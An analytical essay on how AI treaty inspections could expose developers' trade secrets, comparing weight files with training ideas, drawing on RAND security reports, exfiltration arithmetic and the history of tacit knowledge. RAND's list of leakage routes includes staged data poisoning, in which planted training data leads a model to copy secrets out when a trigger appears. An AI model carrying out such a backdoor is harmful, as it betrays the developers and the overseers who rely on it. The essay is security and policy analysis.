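# Ideas and artifacts as AI trade secrets exposed to treaty inspectors

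## What AI inspectors would check and what developers keep secret

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how states and the companies on their territory build and use the most capable AI systems. No such treaty with inspections exists yet. States rarely accept such limits unless they can check that others keep to them, and most proposals for checking include inspections, in which outsiders enter a data centre or a developer's offices and look around. AI developers keep their trade secrets in the same places. Some of these secrets are ideas, such as a way of training a model with less computing power, which a visitor takes simply by understanding them. Others are artifacts, such as the file that holds a finished model. Seeing that file listed on a screen gives a visitor very little without a copy.

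On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. There is no detail so far on what those experts would get to see.

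### What an agreement might limit

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sort possible agreements into five types, in which states transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common goal, prepare together for AI emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. Inspection matters most for regulation. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

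The simplest rules limit quantity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) look for ways to detect data centres larger than the agreement allows and training runs that are unlicensed or exceed a ceiling on computation. Such a ceiling is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> of them.

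Other rules would apply to what the developer has built. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list a range of hypothetical ones in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025): regular tests of leading models for risks to international security, a halt on developing a model while its risks look unmanageable, and restrictions on models specialised for military use. They point out that much of the checking is the same whichever rule the states choose. Someone has to establish which models, data and code the developer used, and then run tests on them. Developers would be most reluctant to show anyone those same models, data and code.

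A more drastic proposal would restrict research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and argues that limits on chips alone would not be enough, since better algorithms and data would keep advancing AI. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would probably learn much more than inspectors counting chips, because they would have to understand both forbidden and permitted techniques well enough to tell them apart.

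### Who inspects, and how

Writers on verification often borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover has to show that it is complying, and the Verifier wants the proof. Baker and colleagues say the Prover can be a company or a government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording a data centre's traffic, uses the term for whoever operates the computing cluster. Harack and colleagues note that each state plays both roles at once under some agreements. An inspector is a person the Verifier sends.

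States can inspect each other directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty can instead assign inspections to a standing body with its own staff, either a new one or one that already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 inspectors.

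*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reviews 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from a standing institution only 47.4 percent of the time. The paper still recommends creating such an institution for AI, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

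The choice between having states inspect each other and creating a standing inspection body also affects secrecy. When states inspect each other, the inspector's employer may well be the rival that would gain most from a developer's methods. A standing body weakens that link, but its staff come from other jobs and eventually leave for new ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, that senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and that the OPCW makes its people leave after seven years. They raise this as a problem of recruitment and retention, but it is also a problem of secrecy, since a competitor would want to hire an inspector good enough to follow what a developer is doing.

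Proposals for AI inspections mostly draw on four activities:

- Inspectors can visit a data centre, where they count the chips, match the chips' identifiers against a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering.
- They can read a developer's code and training records, or have software read them, to find an unlicensed training run or a prohibited method.
- They can test a model by giving it questions and tasks that measure what it is able to do.
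- They can interview researchers and other staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already entitles inspectors to do at the facilities they visit.

Inspections also vary in timing. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, provided for eighteen on-site inspections a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests stationing auditors inside high-risk AI organisations in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a "challenge" inspection of any facility at short notice. The host cannot refuse, but no state has yet demanded one.

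*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", while noting that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The depth of access is negotiable. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run without seeing exactly what tasks the chips are performing. That compromise is easier to picture for chips than for a document that describes how a model works.

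### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Before training, engineers choose its architecture, which is how many layers of calculation it has, how big they are and how they connect. The function also contains a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random.

Training gives the weights their useful values. The developer assembles a dataset, largely text, and chooses the mix, such as how much computer code to include alongside ordinary web pages. A training program feeds a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong its predictions were, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with other batches. Engineers choose settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of examples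 in a batch. Some settings change during the run according to a schedule. For example, the adjustments may grow at first and then shrink towards the end. The mix of data can change too. After this main stage, the developer usually trains the model further to make it more useful, for instance on people's ratings of its answers.

The training recipe consists of the architecture, settings, schedules and data proportions, and much of it could fit on a few pages. The weights are far larger. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, put the storage that leading models need at terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. The weights are also what developers get for the money they spend on training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost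 an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anyone who obtains the weights and can work out the architecture can run the model without paying to train it.

A training transcript is a developer's record of one training run. It contains the code, the settings, references to the data and copies of the weights saved during the run. Wasil and colleagues include these transcripts among the things inspectors would examine, so a single visit could expose both the training recipe and the weights.

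### What the law counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law can protect information in any form. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists two general requirements under American law, though federal and state rules vary somewhat. First, the information must be secret, meaning that the public does not already know it and the firm treats it as a secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality obligations. Second, it must be commercially valuable because it is secret, so that it would lose value if a competitor learned it.

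A file of weights and a sentence about how to set a training schedule can each meet both requirements. Hattingh's examples include model weights, training data, architecture, research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work". Such knowledge can be valuable because a failed experiment can take a great deal of computing time, and a rival who hears about the failure need not repeat it. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability can qualify, and a visitor could learn that from a whiteboard.

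A definition this broad tells a developer what it may try to protect but gives little help in deciding how. It also invites overclaiming. Often it becomes clear whether something is a trade secret only when a court rules on it, and Hattingh argues that until then firms have an incentive to treat every candidate as one. Hattingh was writing about proposed state laws that would make developers publish safety documents, where the worry was that firms would black out too much. A developer facing an inspector would have much the same incentive, and if inspectors accepted every claim, they would have little left to inspect.

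Leaks could harm national security as well as commercial interests. According to Baker and colleagues, states in past arms control cared most about leaks that threatened their security and less about leaks of trade secrets. With advanced AI, the two kinds of leak are hard to separate, because the weights and methods that give a company its lead may also matter to its government.

### Ideas and artifacts

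The legal definition does not cover how a secret leaks, which differs between ideas and artifacts. An idea here is a technique, design choice or piece of know-how that people have taken once they understand it. An artifact is a digital object, such as a dataset or a model's weights, that is useful only to someone who holds a copy. Most of what makes a training recipe valuable is ideas. A single piece of work can involve both. For example, a cleaned dataset is an artifact, while the method for cleaning it is an idea.

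The distinction comes from writing about espionage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness, which named model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the models, as the "two key assets" that American AI companies had to guard against foreign states, above all China. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the algorithmic secrets was more urgent, because stealing weights would only really matter once models became far more powerful, while companies were already working out the methods for building those models. He estimated that stealing the methods would be worth as much to Chinese developers as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

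The essay referred readers to RAND's 2024 report for practical advice. That report covered only weights, though RAND acknowledged that architecture, training data and source code also needed protection. Weights combine the results of all the costly inputs to training, and they are easier to defend. Architecture is much less information, many more employees need to know it, and it can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer".

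Two years later, RAND addressed that harder problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026). The paper covers the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and explicitly excludes weights and raw datasets. "Ideas" here means what the paper calls "algorithmic insights". It contrasts these with weights, which a company can isolate as "discrete digital artifacts".

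All three works are about theft and leakage through hackers, spies, bribed employees and staff who talk too freely at parties. The defences they discuss are meant to keep secrets from people with no right to them. Applying the distinction between ideas and artifacts to treaty inspectors goes beyond these works, and some of the reasoning does not carry over. An inspector has a right to enter. Unlike with a spy, the developer knows who the inspector is and when the visit will take place, and can negotiate in advance over what to show. But a treaty may require the developer to show the inspector a secret that a spy would have to find a way to see.

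Baker and colleagues define a leak as unauthorised access, and they count narrow access to check compliance as authorised. This definition works well enough for artifacts. An inspector can be allowed to examine a weight file on the developer's own machine but not to copy it, and guards or software can enforce that limit. With an idea there may be no such limit to enforce, because an inspector who has read and understood a training recipe, even with permission and for a proper purpose, already has it.

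## How ideas and artifacts leave a guarded site

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to reach the file, copy it, move the copy past the site boundary and run it on other machines. The developer has several chances to stop the file before it leaves the building. An idea is harder to stop, because anyone who has seen or heard it and understood it can carry it out in memory when they go home. To use it, they then have to rebuild it with their own chips, data and staff.

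### Getting a weight file out

The weights of a leading model normally sit on servers in a data centre. RAND (2024) requires developers to keep weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops, from the second of its five security levels upward. That level is meant to stop most professional but opportunistic attackers. Under this rule, a thief who steals a researcher's laptop doesn't get the weights unless the laptop holds a password that gives access to the servers.

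Some employees still need access to those servers. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, imagined a company that lets 50 employees read the full weight file and is 98 percent confident in each of them. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 percent. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far a company should cut the number of people with access, and some wanted it in the low tens. Most people who work with a model only send it text and receive text back, which a program on the server can handle without giving anyone the file.

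Anyone with read access can copy an artifact with an ordinary command. Sometimes a spare copy already exists, such as a backup or a research copy. These often have weaker protection than the original, and a thief needs only one that has been neglected.

Moving the copy is harder because of its size. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast connection of 10 gigabits a second carries that in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The table compares this with a written training recipe and with 10 terabytes of training data, roughly the amount rumoured for OpenAI's GPT-4.

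| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-word training recipe | 16,000 | under 2 millionths of a second | 0.016 seconds |
| A trillion one-byte weights | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| 10 terabytes of training data | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.2 hours | 2.5 years |

One megabit a second is still enough for almost 19,000 words of text every second, so in principle a developer could limit a server to that speed and still answer many users' questions. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind in its fourth security level. Its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought they would be extremely useful, while others expected them to fail against thieves and get in the way of legitimate users. A speed limit also doesn't stop someone from plugging in a portable drive, and one that fits in a pocket can hold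 more than a terabyte.

### One model as a file and as a recipe

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published both the weights of a large model and a technical report on how it trained them, so anyone can compare the two. According to NVIDIA, the American chip-maker, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 23 April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek says the base version, from before the final stages of training, mostly uses one byte per weight, so the file is about 1.6 terabytes. The finished version stores most of its weights in half a byte each, which reduces the file to somewhat over 0.8 terabytes. A thief who could run programs on a developer's server might shrink a stolen file in a similar way before sending it, though this would probably reduce the model's quality.

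Once the file has arrived, running it is easy. Hugging Face gives a command that starts a server running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the user can then send it questions. The machine needs enough memory for the whole file, which in practice means several AI chips. DeepSeek also supplies code that puts a conversation into the format the model expects. Someone who stole only the weights of a secret model would lack these extras and would have to work out the architecture. RAND thought a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Nevo added that this does not always work completely, but called the remaining obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

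The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the same model in a few paragraphs of settings. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so each layer passes on 7,168 numbers for every token. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks called routed experts, plus one that the model always uses. The model uses only six of the 384 for any given token, so 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

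The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, follows largely the same schedule used for a smaller sister model. It rises in a straight line over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 2.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, stays there for most of the run, and then falls along a cosine curve to 2.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Each batch grows to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens.

Settings like these take up very little space. A 300-word recipe is about 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits at eight bits per character, and most people can read it in under two minutes. A one-terabyte weight file is about 500 million times larger. Any limit on transfer speed that still let employees send email would also let them send the recipe.

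300 words would not be a complete recipe. DeepSeek's account of its training data lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents but not their proportions, and the training code is much longer than any summary. But a competent rival does not need a complete recipe, because it already has its own training program and mainly wants to know what to change.

### Taking an idea and rebuilding it

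Nobody can apply the servers-only rule to ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe can exist at once as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can go after whichever is easiest to steal. The researchers who use the recipe need it on their screens and talk about it in meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues urge companies to limit how widely ideas spread, but consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

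How much a visitor learns from a screen depends on what they already know. One example is the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its models, gives three settings for AdamW, a widely used optimizer: 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1. DeepSeek used the same numbers, so a specialist who saw them on a screen would learn next to nothing. However, DeepSeek used AdamW for only a few parts of its model and a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of the rest. If DeepSeek had kept that secret, a specialist looking at the screen would have noticed it immediately, while an inspector trained only to count chips would probably have seen two unfamiliar names.

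People can use an idea without knowing why it works. During training, DeepSeek's engineers ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. They found they could prevent these by using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts for each token. This slows training by about 20 percent while it is active, so their system turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. DeepSeek says a full theoretical explanation is still an open question, but a rival could copy the fix without one.

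The fix is also easy to remember because it fits into a sentence. Exact numbers are harder to retain, but a rival who remembers that a setting was around 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> can test a few nearby values. People can't memorize long and intricate work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy like any other file, so it is partly an artifact.

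Most of the expense is in rebuilding. DeepSeek's engineers could read about Muon, an optimizer invented elsewhere, in work that others had published. They still had to write an efficient version that divides the optimizer's work among many chips, and then train the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A rival with the recipe but no large cluster could not repeat that run.

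### What makes some ideas easier to take than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both a concept and its practical implementation as algorithmic insights, their term for ideas. They sort these insights by when developers use them:

- Before and during the main training run, for example a new architecture or a better way to clean data at scale.
- After that run, for example a method of training the model on people's ratings of its answers.
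- When the finished model is in use, for example a way to run it faster or to connect it to outside tools.

General knowledge that is already public does not count unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

Four properties affect how hard an idea is to protect. One is its complexity and size. Someone can pass on a simple tuning trick in a few sentences of conversation, while a large engineering system is harder to carry off. Another is access, meaning how many people need the idea to do their jobs. A small research team may be able to keep a discovery to itself for a while, but engineers and technical support staff often have to learn it once the company puts it to use.

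An idea's medium is where it exists, such as source code, a slideshow for executives or an expert's memory, and determines how it could be stolen. Observability is how much outsiders can learn about the idea from the finished product. Competitors may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its answers and response times, but a subtle training trick may not be detectable in the product. Inspectors would mostly endanger ideas that are hard to observe from outside, since rivals can learn the others by studying the product.

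An idea's value to a rival also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the idea carries over to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long the idea keeps its advantage before someone else discovers it or something better replaces it, and it can last from weeks to years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They did not measure the value of individual ideas, so this is a judgement based on examples and expert opinion. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It changed the whole field, yet it is compact enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This example shows that a developer cannot count on its best ideas being too complicated to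 leak.

### How RAND collected the routes

The 2026 RAND study drew mainly on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, while the other ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible attacks were and how well defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched published work for real cases. They compared the attackers' estimated abilities with the strength of the defences and adjusted their recommendations where the two did not match.

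The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (espionage that works through people), but the study lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. I expect such a group to know a lot about how secrets get out, and less about how much a rival laboratory could do with a technique it only partly understood.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an idea without permission. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, since a hacker who breaks into a company's network can look for either kind of secret. The other six are specific to ideas:

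- **Elicitation:** drawing information out of someone in conversation.
- **Shoulder surfing:** looking at a screen or workspace in person.
- **Internal surveillance:** placing cameras or microphones inside a building.
- **External surveillance:** watching or listening from outside, for example through a window.
- **Former employees:** learning from people who have left and still remember what they worked on.
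- **Staged data poisoning:** tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger.

Participants worried most about methods that work through people. They also judged some routes, including former employees and simple deception of staff, feasible even for an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.

### What an honest inspector could take by accident

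Elicitation, shoulder surfing and internal surveillance all closely resemble parts of ordinary inspection work, so an inspector allowed to look around and ask questions may learn as much as a spy would.

In elicitation, a spy steers a seemingly innocent conversation so that the other person reveals something without noticing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable, because their field encourages open discussion and they may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. An inspector would ask questions openly and for a legitimate reason, but the answers could still reveal secrets. For example, an inspector who sees that a training run stopped and restarted might ask why, to rule out a hidden training run. A truthful answer might be that the error jumped and the team fixed it by choosing experts with older weights, which would reveal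 a training method.

Shoulder surfing needs only a line of sight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which security testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to capture sensitive information by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The testers were looking for secrets, and any sensitive office information counted, so the figures don't measure how often a passing inspector would pick up a useful training method. They do suggest that offices leave a lot of sensitive information in plain view. An inspector walking to a server room may pass a whiteboard that lists next month's experiments.

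Internal surveillance usually involves a hidden device. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence did not discover until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room while renovating government offices. Inspectors, however, might bring recording equipment openly. A camera meant for chip serial numbers can also capture a screen in the background, and a recorder left running after an interview can pick up a technical discussion. Specialists can study the recordings later, so the inspectors don't need to understand or remember anything on the spot.

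### What each kind of secret gives its taker

Someone who steals a weight file gets a working model straight away. The developer can no longer monitor how people use it, and the thief can train away any built-in refusals. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete. Nevo thought that depended on the thief's purpose. In a contest between countries, newer models reduce a stolen model's value, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. The existence of a better model makes no difference to someone who wants to use a dangerous one to cause a disaster.

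An idea can't be run like a copied model, but whoever takes it can use it to improve one model after another. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows how easily a training recipe carries over within a company. NVIDIA reused the recipe and settings of Nemotron 3 Super "with a few adjustments", lowering the peak learning rate from 4.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> and training on 20 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion. A rival who had learned the earlier recipe could have reused it in the same way.

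Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings. A rival that learned it before publication would not have gained a model to use that day, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. Ideas also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months because of better methods.

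What a taker can do with an idea depends on its resources. A new architecture is of little use without a large cluster, plenty of data and engineers who can implement it, though a group without them could pass the idea to someone better equipped. Methods for improving a finished model are often much cheaper to apply, and a small team could try them on an open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A group with a few servers and no means of training a large model would therefore get more immediate use from weights than from most training recipes. A state with a large AI programme could use either, because it would have the chips, data and staff to turn an overheard idea into a better model. Under an agreement with mutual inspections, that state would also be sending inspectors.

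## Secrets that are part idea and part artifact

Much of what a developer keeps secret is partly an idea and partly an artifact. A settings file, for example, is a digital object, but a visitor can read it in a minute and remember what matters. A useful test is whether a competent reader could reproduce the gain after studying the material for ten minutes and carrying nothing out. If so, a visitor can take the secret away as an idea, even if the developer keeps it in a locked file.

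### The ten-minute test

A competent reader here is a specialist who works on similar models and can return to their own chips, data and colleagues. They have only ten minutes to look, but may take months to rebuild what they saw. The limit is arbitrary, but ten minutes is enough to read about 2,400 words, and many valuable secrets are much shorter. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people can keep algorithmic secrets in their heads and pass them on in a sentence or two.

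The test also needs a way to measure the gain, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has one that would work. It builds on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. An AI agent starts from the code behind one record and tries to match the next. It may get a hint about what changed, in pseudocode (a near-English outline of the program) or ordinary language. The score is the time the agent saves divided by the time the next record-holder saved. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches eight and a half, it has recovered 75 percent of the gain. A rival who had glimpsed a secret recipe could be scored the same way, and "reproduce" can reasonably mean recovering most of the gain.

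### Code, settings, curves and data

A training program can have tens of thousands of lines. Reading 30,000 of them in ten minutes would mean reading 50 lines a second, so the program as a whole is an artifact. But a rival that already has a working program needs only the lines that differ, and there may be just one that matters. Whether the secret gets out then depends on whether the visitor happens to see that line. Engineers track their changes with software that makes such lines easy to find. It shows each change separately, with the old version beside the new one and often a note explaining the purpose, so a visitor could learn more from ten minutes with that history than from a whole day with the program.

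Some gains come from many small decisions throughout a program. For example, a system that divides work efficiently among thousands of chips may owe its speed to hundreds of such decisions. An inspector could learn the general approach in ten minutes, but would get only a small part of the gain from it.

Settings files are short, so the reader can usually take in everything important. Unusual settings are the most valuable to a specialist, but a value tuned carefully for one model may be wrong for a model of another size.

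A loss curve is a graph of a model's error over the course of training. On its own, it shows how well a run went but not how the developer achieved that result, so a rival could not reproduce anything from it. The labels may reveal more. If a screen shows two curves labeled with the names of two methods, a visitor learns which method worked better without having to run the experiment.

Curves from models of different sizes can reveal a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as the developer uses more computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count discoveries of scaling laws as ideas. A common form is L = E + A/C<sup>b</sup>, where L is the final error, C is the computing power used, and E, A and b are constants. Three exact points would determine the three constants, and a specialist can memorize three pairs of numbers. Real measurements are noisy, so three points would give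 only a rough formula, but even that could help a rival judge how far ahead the developer's methods are and whether a much larger run would be worth the money.

With training data, the proportions of each kind of data are an idea and the dataset itself is an artifact. An inspector can easily remember that a developer uses 30 percent computer code and doubles the share of mathematics near the end of training. Whether this is enough for a rival to reproduce the improvement in the model depends on what data the rival can get. Anyone can collect public web pages and code, so for these the proportions may be most of the secret. If the improvement comes from a million solutions that paid experts wrote for the developer, knowing their share of the mix doesn't help much without the solutions themselves.

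### What a weight file shows without a copy

Nobody can memorize a model's weights. Writing down a trillion of them at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. But a weight file usually also includes a list of named blocks and their shapes, which the program loading the file uses to put the weights in the right places. A name might identify a block as part of expert 40 in layer 12, and the shape gives the number of rows and columns.

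This list is short enough to skim, and a specialist can work out much of the architecture from it. For a model built like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would show 61 layers, 384 routed experts in each, and many blocks with one side 7,168 numbers long, the model's width. The developer could replace the blocks' names with meaningless codes, but their shapes are harder to disguise because the calculations depend on them.

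The list doesn't show that the model uses only six routed experts for each token, because developers normally store that setting separately. It doesn't show the learning rate or the data proportions either. However, copies saved during training often contain extra data for resuming the run after an interruption, including running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight. AdamW keeps two and Muon keeps one, so a specialist could probably tell from the list which optimizer the developer used.

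Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Partly for this reason, they treat security for ideas as an addition to security for weights, and a company that wants to protect its ideas has to secure the underlying models first.

### Skills that nobody can fully write down

Some secrets, such as tacit knowledge, fail the ten-minute test even though there is no large file to copy. Tacit knowledge is a kind of idea that people cannot take just by seeing it. It is skill gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which few people could explain and nobody learns from written instructions.

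*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The TEA laser worked at atmospheric pressure, which physicists had been trying to achieve to get more power. It was neither large nor very expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

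Collins, a sociologist, visited the British laboratories in 1971 and later interviewed staff at the North American ones involved. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the hosts didn't know which details mattered. For example, one laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

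Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit, because some physicists withheld information on purpose. One admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also suspected that etiquette allowed visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it. These habits make it hard to say how much of the difficulty came from skills that nobody could write down.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a later case. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat the measurements, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

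Nuclear weapons are a more demanding case, because governments had far more money and far stronger reasons to succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, so if all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* presents the evidence, including interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff. The physicists who planned the first bomb badly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The Los Alamos laboratory, which he went on to direct, had about 3,000 technical staff by 1945.

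The Soviet atomic bomb programme is the closest thing to a test of a stolen recipe. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, but it too took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

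The Soviet delay had other causes, especially the huge effort of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so it doesn't show exactly how much the need for tacit knowledge slowed the programme. MacKenzie also concedes that later programmes could learn from earlier ones how hard the task was, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. Five states besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons successfully by the time of the study, so the need for tacit knowledge at most delayed them.

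This history should only partly reassure a developer expecting inspectors. In Collins's study, visits conveyed know-how that documents did not. An inspector who returns often and talks to the same engineers has some of the advantages of the visiting physicists in that study, although the physicists came to learn and most of their hosts were willing to help.

### Can coding agents fill in the gaps?

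Training a model involves tacit knowledge too. Experienced researchers learn to sense when a run is going wrong and which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones. A rival who has only glimpsed a recipe also has to work out many ordinary details that the developer's engineers have already settled. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, can now do part of this work.

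In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent around three kinds of tacit knowledge that Collins distinguished in later work. Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know it from earlier work, and the agent looks for it in the code of related papers. Somatic knowledge comes from practice, which the agent imitates by running its program and fixing what goes wrong. Collective knowledge is a research community's shared habits, which the agent infers from many similar programs. The agent's programs for 40 recent papers differed in performance from the official versions by an average of 10.04 percent.

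Li and colleagues count something as tacit only if an agent can work it out once it has all these resources. Their definition therefore excludes knowledge that no agent can recover, and their result doesn't indicate how much of that knowledge exists. A secret method may also have fewer related publications for an agent to learn from than a method in an academic paper.

Two other experiments from 2026 came to very different results:

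- Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave agents the text of four papers and barred them from using the authors' code. In twelve runs, the agents matched all 158 of the results they had set out to reproduce.
- Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 recent papers. The best agent succeeded with 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and weights, and 27 percent of those without weights. Where the authors had released no code, the best agent managed only 15 percent.

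The perfect score probably overstates what agents can do with an unfamiliar method. The agents in that experiment chose which results to match and set their own criteria for success. Three of the four papers dated from 2016 or 2017 and were well known, so the underlying language model may have been trained on programs for the same methods. Numerical accuracy also varied between runs.

The 15 percent is probably an underestimate. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest available, and gave each one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which a human engineer could correct. Hans and Bilionis had designed their system to prevent agents from stopping early. It required them to keep records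 and pass outside checks before they could finish.

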